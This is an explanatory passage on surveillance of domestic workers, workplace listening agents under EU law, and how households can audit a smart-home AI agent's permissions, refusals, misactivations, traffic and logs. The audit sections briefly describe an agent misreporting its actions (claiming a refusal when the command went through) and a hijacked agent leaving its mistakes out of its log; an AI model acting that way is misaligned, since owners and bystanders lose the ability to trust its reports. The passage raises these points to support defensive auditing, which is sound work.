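A private home lacks the complaints office of a clinic and the personnel department that a company usually has. Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao (2026), in *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox*, studied what happened in homes in Jordan after the country passed a data protection law in 2023. They reanalysed 30 interviews from 2022 and conducted 28 more in 2025, 16 of them with people interviewed in 2022. The 2025 participants were seven domestic workers, seven members of households that employed such workers, five technology policymakers, five rights activists and four experts in labour law.

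Most domestic workers in Jordan are migrants, and under the kafala, or sponsorship, system they can't resign, change employers or leave the country without their employer's written approval. In 2022 the employers mostly justified cameras by safety and trust. By 2025 they were also citing the absence of a legal ban. "The law does not say we cannot use cameras," one said. A labour-law expert said nobody checks whether households comply.

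Workers described more devices in 2025 than in 2022. In 2022, some workers questioned the monitoring or tried to negotiate. In 2025, workers mostly adjusted their behaviour to it, which an activist attributed to the consequences of refusing. One worker said that nobody had asked her about the camera, and that she had started "acting for the camera" instead of just doing her job.

The law made people more aware of privacy, but it didn't clearly cover homes, so employers could treat anything it didn't forbid as permitted. Employers thus gained a new justification for monitoring that the law might have been expected to restrain. Albayaydh and colleagues call this the compliance paradox.

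The study can't establish that the law caused the change. Connected devices spread during the same three years, the study had no comparison country without such a law, and only four of the seven workers in 2025 had taken part in 2022. The paper therefore goes too far in stating that it "proves" transparency rules strengthen employers in very unequal settings. But the mechanism is believable, and it doesn't require a system as harsh as kafala. A nanny in Europe or America whose visa depends on her job could hear the same argument from her employers and might find it just as hard to answer.

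Among other remedies, the researchers recommend physical controls such as lens covers, which protect a worker even if nobody enforces the law. But if a household employer can dismiss her for using one, she also needs permission in advance.

### Why European regulators distrust an employee's consent

Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if the person gives it freely. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board considers this unlikely at work, because employees can seldom refuse an employer without fearing some disadvantage. The Board accepts consent in the rare cases where refusing has no adverse consequences. In its example, a film crew wants to film part of an office, and employees who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere in the building until filming ends.

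An employer therefore usually needs a different legal basis. Some processing, such as recording hours to pay wages, is necessary to meet a legal obligation or carry out the employment contract. For a meeting assistant, the employer would more likely rely on a legitimate interest. The employer would have to show that the recording is necessary for that interest, that a less intrusive method wouldn't do, and that the effect on employees doesn't outweigh the benefit. Employees can object. Using voiceprints to identify people or processing health information requires an additional justification, and national employment law may set further conditions.

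A clinic in the EU can often use providing care, rather than consent, as its legal basis for keeping notes. It still has to tell patients what it does with their data, and other laws may require it to ask before recording. Asking is worthwhile even when the law doesn't require a clinic or an employer to do so, because people sometimes have reasons to refuse that nobody else could have guessed.

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the medical exception narrowly, so general monitoring of employees' stress isn't covered by it. Tiredness and pain don't count as emotions under the Act, so the ban doesn't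 stop an employer from using an alarm that detects drowsy drivers.

The ban covers inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A meeting assistant that rates employees' enthusiasm by their tone of voice is illegal, but one that rates it from the words in a transcript probably isn't, even though the employees might suffer the same consequences. How the ban applies to a nanny is unclear, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on users. The parents should assume that employing someone isn't purely personal, so they should never let an agent report that the nanny sounds irritable.

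### Deploying a listening agent at work

An employer or clinic that wants to use a listening agent should take these steps in order, because the first two can rule out a recording before anyone has to object to it.

1. Write down one purpose and the uses it excludes. "List the decisions from the weekly planning meeting" is specific enough to test, while "improve productivity" isn't. Exclude staff appraisals and the training of the supplier's models.
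2. Test whether the purpose needs a recording. For two weeks, let one person take notes in the meeting, or have the doctor dictate a summary after the patient leaves. If that works nearly as well, don't deploy the agent.
3. Tell people before they arrive, in the meeting invitation or the appointment message. Say who receives the sound, how long they keep it and what else they do with it, since the New York survey suggests that these details change many people's answers. Tell them again before the agent starts, for the benefit of anyone who missed the message.
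4. Offer an equal alternative. A patient who refuses should get the same appointment with the same doctor, who takes notes by hand. In a meeting, the agent should stay off for everybody if one person refuses, and people should be able to refuse privately, so that the manager doesn't learn who it was.
5. Limit who can open the record. The people who attended a meeting get the notes, but managers who weren't there don't, and nobody can search across meetings for one employee's remarks. A manager investigating a specific complaint should need a second person's approval. In a clinic, only the staff treating the patient should have access to the recording.
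6. Delete the sound once the participants have had a chance to correct the notes, and within a week at most. The contract should require the supplier to delete its copies too, because cancelling Otter's access, for example, doesn't remove what it has already collected, according to Barnes & Thornburg. Anyone who disputes the notes should be able to have the recording held. Saucedo's might have settled whether anyone had asked him.
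7. Name a person who takes complaints and can suspend the agent. It shouldn't be the employee's manager, the patient's doctor or whoever bought the product.

Under the fourth step, one person's objection in a meeting deprives everybody of the notes, including a deaf colleague who relies on the transcript. Live captions that the system deletes at once would meet that colleague's need without keeping a record, so the employer should offer captions separately from recording.

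### The same steps for the nanny

Suppose the parents in the invented household want the kitchen display to listen throughout the nanny's shift and send them an evening summary of what their daughter ate, how long she slept and what she talked about. The purpose is specific and reasonable, but the plan fails the second step because the nanny can tell them most of this in five minutes when they get home, without anyone recording 27 hours of her week. If she finds it easier, she can dictate a short note to the display, which lets her decide when the recording starts and what it contains.

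The remaining steps apply to the devices the household already uses. The parents should describe these devices in the job offer, in a language the nanny reads well, before she gives up her previous job. If she first hears about the doorbell and the lock's log on her first morning, she can't refuse them without losing her income.

The equal alternative is a metal key instead of a personal code, a paper timesheet, and a doorbell that the parents pause when the worker arrives and leaves. Her pay and hours should stay the same. Whichever option she chooses, her contract should let her close the display's shutter and turn off its microphone without asking or explaining.

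The parents should agree not to use doorbell clips or the lock's log to judge her work or reduce her pay, unless she has accepted that use beforehand and can see the same records. They may reasonably want an exception if they suspect someone has harmed the child. In that case, they should look only at records from the relevant day and tell her what they looked at as soon as doing so wouldn't endanger the child or obstruct an investigation.

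The household can keep the retention periods it has already chosen. On her last day, the parents should give her a copy of her lock entries so she can check her final pay. They should then remove her code and any voice profile.

The household can't offer much of a complaints process, because the nanny would be complaining to the people she is complaining about. An agency or a union can help if she has one, and in Europe she can go to the data protection regulator. Otherwise, she and the parents could name someone they all trust to hear a dispute. The parents can also promise in writing not to dismiss her for objecting to a device, but they could still do so and give a different reason.

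## Auditing what an agent can reach and what it does

The parents have promised the nanny that the kitchen microphone stays off once she turns it off, and that they won't use doorbell clips to judge her work. An audit can test the promise about the microphone fairly well but can barely test the one about the clips, because no device records whether a parent thinks less of her after watching one.

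The audit below starts with what the household can read on a screen and ends with what only the company knows. It follows this order because people have to remember that a camera exists before they can test whether it rejects a request.

### List devices, accounts and permissions

The router's list of connected devices is more reliable than memory, because it includes the old tablet in a drawer that is still signed in to the doorbell. For each device, the parents should write down where it is, which people and phones can log in, which outside apps have access, and what the agent may do with it. They should sign out anything nobody recognises.

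That list doesn't show which services the devices offer one another inside the home. Girish, Hu and colleagues studied this in *In the Room Where It Happens* (2023), using a laboratory with 93 smart-home devices. They recorded the devices' traffic, ran 2,335 phone apps on the same network, and added data from 13,487 devices in about 3,800 homes. They also scanned the laboratory devices, sending each one requests to find out which services it would provide. A third of them ran a basic web server, but only 15% produced that kind of traffic while the researchers were recording. A household that only monitors its network traffic will therefore miss some of what a scan can find.

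One camera gave the scanner a snapshot without requiring a login. TP-Link devices sent their location, as plain latitude and longitude, to any device on the network that requested it. Amazon's Echo speakers searched the whole local network every day and contacted 83% of the other devices individually. Some searching is normal, because a speaker has to find the lights before it can switch them on. But Amazon's Alexa app also sent the company the hardware address of a smart plug that nobody had connected to Alexa.

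These tests date mostly from late 2022, and the researchers reported the flaws to the manufacturers, who have probably fixed some of them, but the risk to bystanders is more lasting. Google's speakers searched for certain devices every 20 seconds, and Girish and colleagues point out that frequent searches can reveal when phones enter and leave a home. If the nanny's phone uses the family's Wi-Fi, these searches could create another record of her hours. A guest network that separates her phone from the household's devices reduces this risk, although the router will still detect when her phone connects.

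### Compare access granted with access used

Suppose that in July the household's agent holds 12 permissions. Ten come from the household's permission table, split into single readings and commands, and the parents have since added the delivery app and a new smoke alarm. Over 30 days the agent uses five: the doorbell's labels, the delivery app, the lock signal behind the safe-return alert, spoken requests, and starting the vacuum. The unused share is

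(12 − 5) / 12 = 58%

Of the other seven permissions, the parents should remove three, which is a quarter of the agent's total. They should keep the smoke alarm permission, which went unused only because there was no fire, and press the alarm's test button every month. The thermostat's motion reading went unused because the heating is off in July, so they can suspend that permission until October. They can keep the permissions to stop the vacuum and to hear that it is stuck, since neither exposes anybody. The family locks the door by hand, so the parents can remove the permissions to lock it and to check that it is locked. They can also remove the permission to take a picture of the hob. It is the only one of the seven that uses a camera in a room where the nanny works, and a parent could approve a single picture by phone if they ever needed one.

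Heavy use doesn't prove that a permission is the right size, either. If the agent read the doorbell's labels 2,000 times to announce 25 parcels, it was probably reading them for something else, or far more often than it needed to. The parents should also look for single tasks that used many days of data, such as answering one question by collecting a month of returns. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism in the research they reviewed that used an agent's original task to limit what it could piece together from permitted readings, so somebody has to check afterwards to find such a breach.

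### Test whether denied actions are really refused

Every "No" in the permission table needs a test. For example, a friend whose voice the system doesn't know can ask the agent from the porch to unlock the door while a parent stands inside. A parent can ask for the nanny's arrival times this month. To test the ban on kitchen pictures during her shift, the parents should pick a day when she is away, set the schedule as if she were working, and close the shutter so that a failure exposes nobody. They can easily test an expiry date by setting a permission to end in five minutes and trying it after six.

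Testers should check the state of the device rather than rely on the agent's reply. The reply may describe a failed attempt when none was made, or a refusal when the command has already gone through. For a lock, testers should look at the bolt and at the activity history kept by the lock's maker. They should also repeat the request by every route, including the phone app, the maker's website and any second platform that shares the device. On the Ecovacs vacuums, for example, only the app enforced the camera's PIN.

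When ordinary software enforces a rule, one test of the rule, plus a few near the start and end of the hours it covers, is usually enough, because the same input should get the same answer. A model's own judgement varies with the wording of the request and from one attempt to the next, so 20 refusals are weak evidence that it will refuse the next request.

Settings may also take effect late. *Balancing Usability and Compliance in AI Smart Devices* (De Clark, Bobkova and Shrestha, 2026) examined the privacy controls of a Google Home Mini, an Amazon Echo Dot and Apple's Siri on a laptop in autumn 2025. Changes on Alexa and Siri were delayed or lacked visible confirmation. The study had only three evaluators and three young adults trying the menus, and it covered settings and policies rather than what the companies' servers did. Still, it is easy to repeat a failed test the next day before concluding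 that the control is broken.

### Measure misactivations

For *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues played 134 hours of television drama and comedy to seven smart speakers, twice in the United States and twice in Britain, for a total of 536 hours. They filmed the speakers' lights, checked Amazon's and Google's online records of each activation, and measured outgoing traffic at a router. They counted an activation as a misactivation if the subtitles around it didn't contain the wake word.

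The usually quoted rate of 0.95 misactivations an hour comes from one speaker, set to the wake word "Echo", during one series. Across two playings of all the American material, the worst speaker had 54 different misactivations, or at most 0.4 an hour. Phrases that activated speakers set to "Echo" included "pickle" and "head coach". Most misactivations lasted a few seconds, but on some devices a tenth lasted about ten seconds or more, long enough to record a diagnosis or a name. Dubois and colleagues found no evidence that any company caused them on purpose.

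These speakers are now old and heard almost continuous dialogue, so unsurprisingly their rates far exceed the one to three a month per device in the court evidence against Amazon. The method is still good, and a household can copy it by filming the speaker's light with a phone. It won't work for HomeView's ambient camera sensing, because Apple's exclaves leave the light off in that mode.

Newer software may hide some misactivations from the people in the room. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) describes a layer that judges, after the assistant has transcribed speech, whether anyone meant to address it. If not, the assistant silently ignores the words. This spares the family a pointless reply, but the reply would also have alerted them to the misactivation. The researchers tested the layer on 3,667 interactions with a commercial assistant, of which 1,309 (36%) were unintentional. That share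 reflects how they assembled the test set, so it isn't an estimate of the rate in people's homes.

The parents should run their own test by playing recorded speech when nobody else is home, because leaving the microphone on to see whether it picks up the nanny would create the recordings they want to prevent. The test speech should include every language spoken in the house. In the television study, Spanish dialogue and mumbled or heavily accented English seemed to cause more misactivations, though the researchers couldn't separate these causes cleanly.

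Suppose the parents play 300 different one-minute recordings, none containing the wake word, and see no unwanted upload. If the true chance of an upload is *p* per minute, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent trials is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1% per minute

A quicker way to estimate the limit is to divide three by the number of trials. The nanny works 27 hours a week, or 1,620 minutes, so if she talks throughout, a clean test is still consistent with up to about 16 uploads a week. To lower the limit to one a week, the parents would need 4,860 clean minutes, or 81 hours of recordings.

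This calculation depends on the trials being independent, which is its weak point. In the television study, most misactivations occurred in fewer than a quarter of the repeat plays, while a minority happened nearly every time. Playing one recording 300 times is therefore poor evidence of how the device would respond to other kitchen conversations. The calculation also assumes that the parents' method detects every upload. If it catches only four in five, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.25% per minute.

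### Watch the network traffic

A smart speaker encrypts sound before sending it, using keys it shares with the company's server. The router doesn't have those keys, so it can record where the packets went, when, and how large they were, but it can't recover the sound.

The size and timing of network traffic can still help detect when a speaker is likely recording. Dubois and colleagues left each speaker idle for a week, then asked it simple questions at least 135 times. An idle third-generation Echo Dot never sent more than about 8.9 kilobytes a second to the relevant server, while its traffic during a question always peaked at 15.5 or more. They set the threshold halfway between, at about 12.2, and treated anything above it as a likely recording. The method failed on Apple's HomePod because its idle traffic sometimes peaked at 146 kilobytes a second, while a question could produce as little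 as 6.9.

Instead of building such a detector, a parent can use IoT Inspector, a free program that lists the internet addresses each device contacts, the countries they are in, and how often the device contacts advertising and tracking companies. *Evaluating Smart Home Device User Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations* (2026) used it in a study that 35 people completed. People who declined to share data could still run it privately at home. The program could show that a supposedly local vacuum contacts a server every night, but it would be harder to catch a camera that saves its pictures and uploads them later, mixed in with a software update.

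Encrypted traffic from AI assistants can reveal more than its destination. *Whisper Leak* (2025) trained software to recognise whether somebody was asking a chatbot about a chosen sensitive topic, using only the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets in the reply. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes other work that identified which agent had produced a sample of traffic, with an F1 score of 0.866 (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). These methods give probabilities and can't identify which person was using the agent. They are of little use to an honest owner, but they suggest that whoever controls the router may be able to guess what others in the house discuss with a chatbot. The parents should therefore record traffic only from the devices they are auditing, and only during the test.

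No independent study of network traffic from Alexa+ or Gemini for Home seems to have appeared yet. The closest recent work concerns AI assistants in web browsers, which according to UC Davis collect and share sensitive data without users' knowledge. Researchers can examine a browser's data before encryption because the browser runs on the user's own computer, but they can rarely do this with a sealed speaker.

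### What happens inside the company

Even someone who can see all the traffic on a home network can't tell what a company does with a recording after receiving it. The packets are the same whether the company answers the question and discards the audio or keeps it to build a profile, so researchers have had to look for side effects of how the company uses the recording.

In *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues (2022) set up nine Echo speakers for nine invented people, each with their own Amazon account and one interest, such as fashion or pets. They installed up to 50 Alexa apps for each interest and talked to them, and left a tenth speaker idle. Nearly all of the apps communicated through Amazon, so the researchers couldn't tell from the traffic what happened to the data next. Instead, they visited 200 websites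 from each account and recorded how much advertisers bid to show that person an ad.

Six of the nine invented people attracted significantly higher bids than the idle account. The paper's figure of bids up to 30 times higher needs careful reading, because it compares the largest bids for the health and fitness account with the idle account's average. The health and fitness account's bids weren't significantly higher overall. The general finding is still convincing, partly because Amazon's own files listed interests it had inferred for three of the accounts. Amazon's policies hadn't clearly disclosed this practice before the research.

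Asking a company for its files is more direct, and any customer can do it where the law gives them that right. *Echoes of Privacy* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues, 2024) used this method in 1,171 experiments over 20 months, with 24,530 questions to Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri. It found no profile labels from Siri. Google sometimes assigned labels to new accounts that nobody had used, and labels on Google and Amazon could take days to appear. An owner who requests the files the morning after a test may therefore see no labels only because they have not appeared yet.

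### Request the data, delete it, and ask again

The parents can ask the display a recognisable question on a known date, such as how many teapots there are in Lisbon. A few weeks later, they request a copy of the account's data and search the recordings, transcripts, descriptions and stored memories for any mention of teapots. They then delete the question, wait for as long as the company says deletion takes, and request another copy.

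If the teapots are still there, deletion has failed. If they are gone, the company may have deleted them or just left them out of the copy. When Iqbal and colleagues made one of their later requests to Amazon, the reply had no advertising interests file for five accounts. One was the health and fitness account, for which an earlier reply had listed interests. Another request didn't produce the missing files. A missing file doesn't prove that the company deleted the data. The FTC alleged, for example, that Amazon kept transcripts after customers deleted the recordings.

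The download may also contain the nanny's requests for songs and timers, or clips of the neighbour. The parents should search it for the planted phrase rather than browse it, and delete it when they finish so that the audit doesn't leave a new copy of everyone's data on a laptop.

### Repeat after updates

Test results go out of date. In the television study, some phrases that had regularly woken the Echo Dots in November 2019 rarely did so the following February, although the researchers played the same sound. That change was an improvement, but when Amazon withdrew on-device processing in March 2025, any February audit that had confirmed local processing was out of date.

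The parents should repeat the refusal tests and review the permissions after a major software update, a new device, a change in the company's terms, a change of nanny or the departure of anyone with a login. They need to repeat the test with the 81 hours of recordings only when they get a new speaker or a new wake-word system. Even a conscientious family is unlikely to do all of this more than once a year, so a good product would run the refusal tests itself after each update and tell everyone in the house, not only the owner, if one failed.

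### What the audit log should contain

An audit log records what an agent accessed and did, when, and on whose authority. It needs seven fields, shown here with two entries from the invented household.

| Field | A refused command | A permitted picture |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Tuesday 1 December, 11:22 | Saturday 5 December, 15:02 |
| Data or action | Unlock, front door | One still picture, kitchen |
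| Purpose | None accepted | Check the hob |
| Authority | Unrecognised voice, treated as a guest | One parent's login, under a one-time approval |
| Recipient | None; the lock received nothing | That parent's phone |
| Result | Refused under the household ban | Sent; nobody in the house |
| Deletion date | Entry: 31 December | Picture: 5 December, 16:02; entry: 4 January |

The program that checks tool calls should write the log entries, because a hijacked agent could leave out its own mistakes. Real systems seem most likely to lack the authority field. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. Even a complete entry proves only which login somebody used, so if one parent logs in with the other's password, the entry will have the wrong parent's name.

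Each log entry can include a hash of the previous one, so that alterations can be detected. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and changing even one letter of the data changes the code. If someone edits Tuesday's entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in Wednesday's. A parent with full control of the computer could rebuild the whole chain, so the system should send the latest hash every week to someone else, such as the nanny. She could keep it on her phone without being able to read the log, and later use it to show that someone had rewritten the entries. Hashes can't reveal an event that the program never recorded.

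The chain must also allow deletion. If the system links the codes instead of the full entries, it can erase an entry's text on its deletion date and keep only its code. It should mix a random number into each code and erase that number along with the text. Otherwise, somebody could recover a short entry by trying likely wordings until one produced the same code.

### When the log becomes a way to watch people

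A complete log could undo much of the privacy protection the permissions provide. For example, if it kept the exact time of every safe-return alert for a month, it would recreate the record of the nanny's hours that the household deletes each day. Surapani and colleagues describe the same tension in workplace systems and suggest encrypting sensitive fields, limiting who can read the log and for what purpose, and setting retention periods.

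In this home, the system needs to log only a daily count of routine readings, such as "doorbell labels, 46 readings", which is enough to calculate the share of unused permissions. It should keep full entries for refused commands, remote viewing, changes to permissions and anything that produced a picture. These entries should not contain anyone's spoken words or a description of a person. The nanny should be able to read the entries about her and the changes that affect her. Nobody should be able to search the log by person.

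A controlling partner is a harder problem, because the log that reveals their spying can also reveal the other person's attempts to avoid it. If it records that somebody turned off the bedroom microphone at 22:10, the partner may demand to know why. The log should therefore record access to a sensor, but not when a person closes a shutter or turns off a microphone. It should also record who reads it, and it should not send live entries to a phone.

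Nobody should be able to secretly delete log entries, because an abusive partner would use that power too. Limits like this help only if the partner can't switch them off, and whoever holds the usual single administrator account can. Someone who is being watched may need to save a copy of the log outside the home as evidence, but downloading it could alert the partner. It is safer for them to talk to a domestic abuse adviser, from a device the partner can't reach, before removing anyone's access.

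### Testers, labels and regulators

Most families will never scan their home network, so they depend on checks by others. Independent testers can take a device apart, compare many models and attempt attacks that would be unwise at home. Their results apply to the versions and settings they tested. When the manufacturer pays for the test, as DJI did, it helps decide what the testers examine.

In the United States, a security label could give shoppers some of this information at the point of sale, but they can't use it yet. The Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label for connected products, run by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). A QR code on the label would lead to information such as how long the manufacturer promises security updates and how to set up the product safely. *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that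 officials were still working out the testing requirements in late October. The FCC has proposed that manufacturers renew each product's certification every three years, and is considering more frequent checks for baby monitors, home security cameras and products sold for children. *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) reports that the public can comment until 23 December.

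Three years is a long time for a product whose software can change overnight, so the more frequent checks would be worthwhile for anything with a camera. But the mark concerns cybersecurity, so a camera could qualify for it and still let parents watch the nanny all day.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is compulsory and broader, but most of it doesn't apply yet. Under the 2024 regulation's timetable, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, first warning the authorities within 24 hours. The main requirements, including secure design and security updates for a support period of normally at least five years, apply from 11 December 2027. The regulation lists home assistants, smart locks, security cameras and baby monitors among its "important" products, which face stricter assessment, though manufacturers can do the assessment themselves if they fully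 follow recognised European standards. When someone exploits a flaw, the manufacturer must tell affected users, but this may not include a nanny without an account.

Regulators can demand evidence that outside tests cannot reveal, such as internal emails and lists of which employees could open a video. The FTC's 2023 case against Ring depended on such evidence, but it came about six years after a Ring employee watched video from women's cameras.

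| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves out | What the nanny can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | This home's settings, refusals and traffic | The company's internal use | Whatever the parents let her watch or read |
| Independent test | Flaws in a particular model and version | This home's settings and later updates | That the model passed, if the results are public |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | Security requirements met, once products carry it | How the owner uses the device | The product's status and promised support, by scanning the code |
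| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Secure design and updates, from December 2027 | Whether this use of the camera is fair | The CE mark and the support period, not the settings |
| Regulator's inspection | Internal access, retention and use | Most companies, most of the time | Published findings; in Europe she can also complain |

None of these checks lets the nanny confirm by herself that a particular camera isn't recording at a given moment. One of the domestic workers in Jordan told Albayaydh and colleagues that there had once been perhaps one camera, but now there were devices everywhere and she couldn't know what was recording or when. The nanny can check a single device without any expertise if its shutter is closed or, for a display, if it's unplugged. For the other devices, the parents could let her choose a few of the refusal tests, run them in front of her, and repeat this whenever she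 asks.
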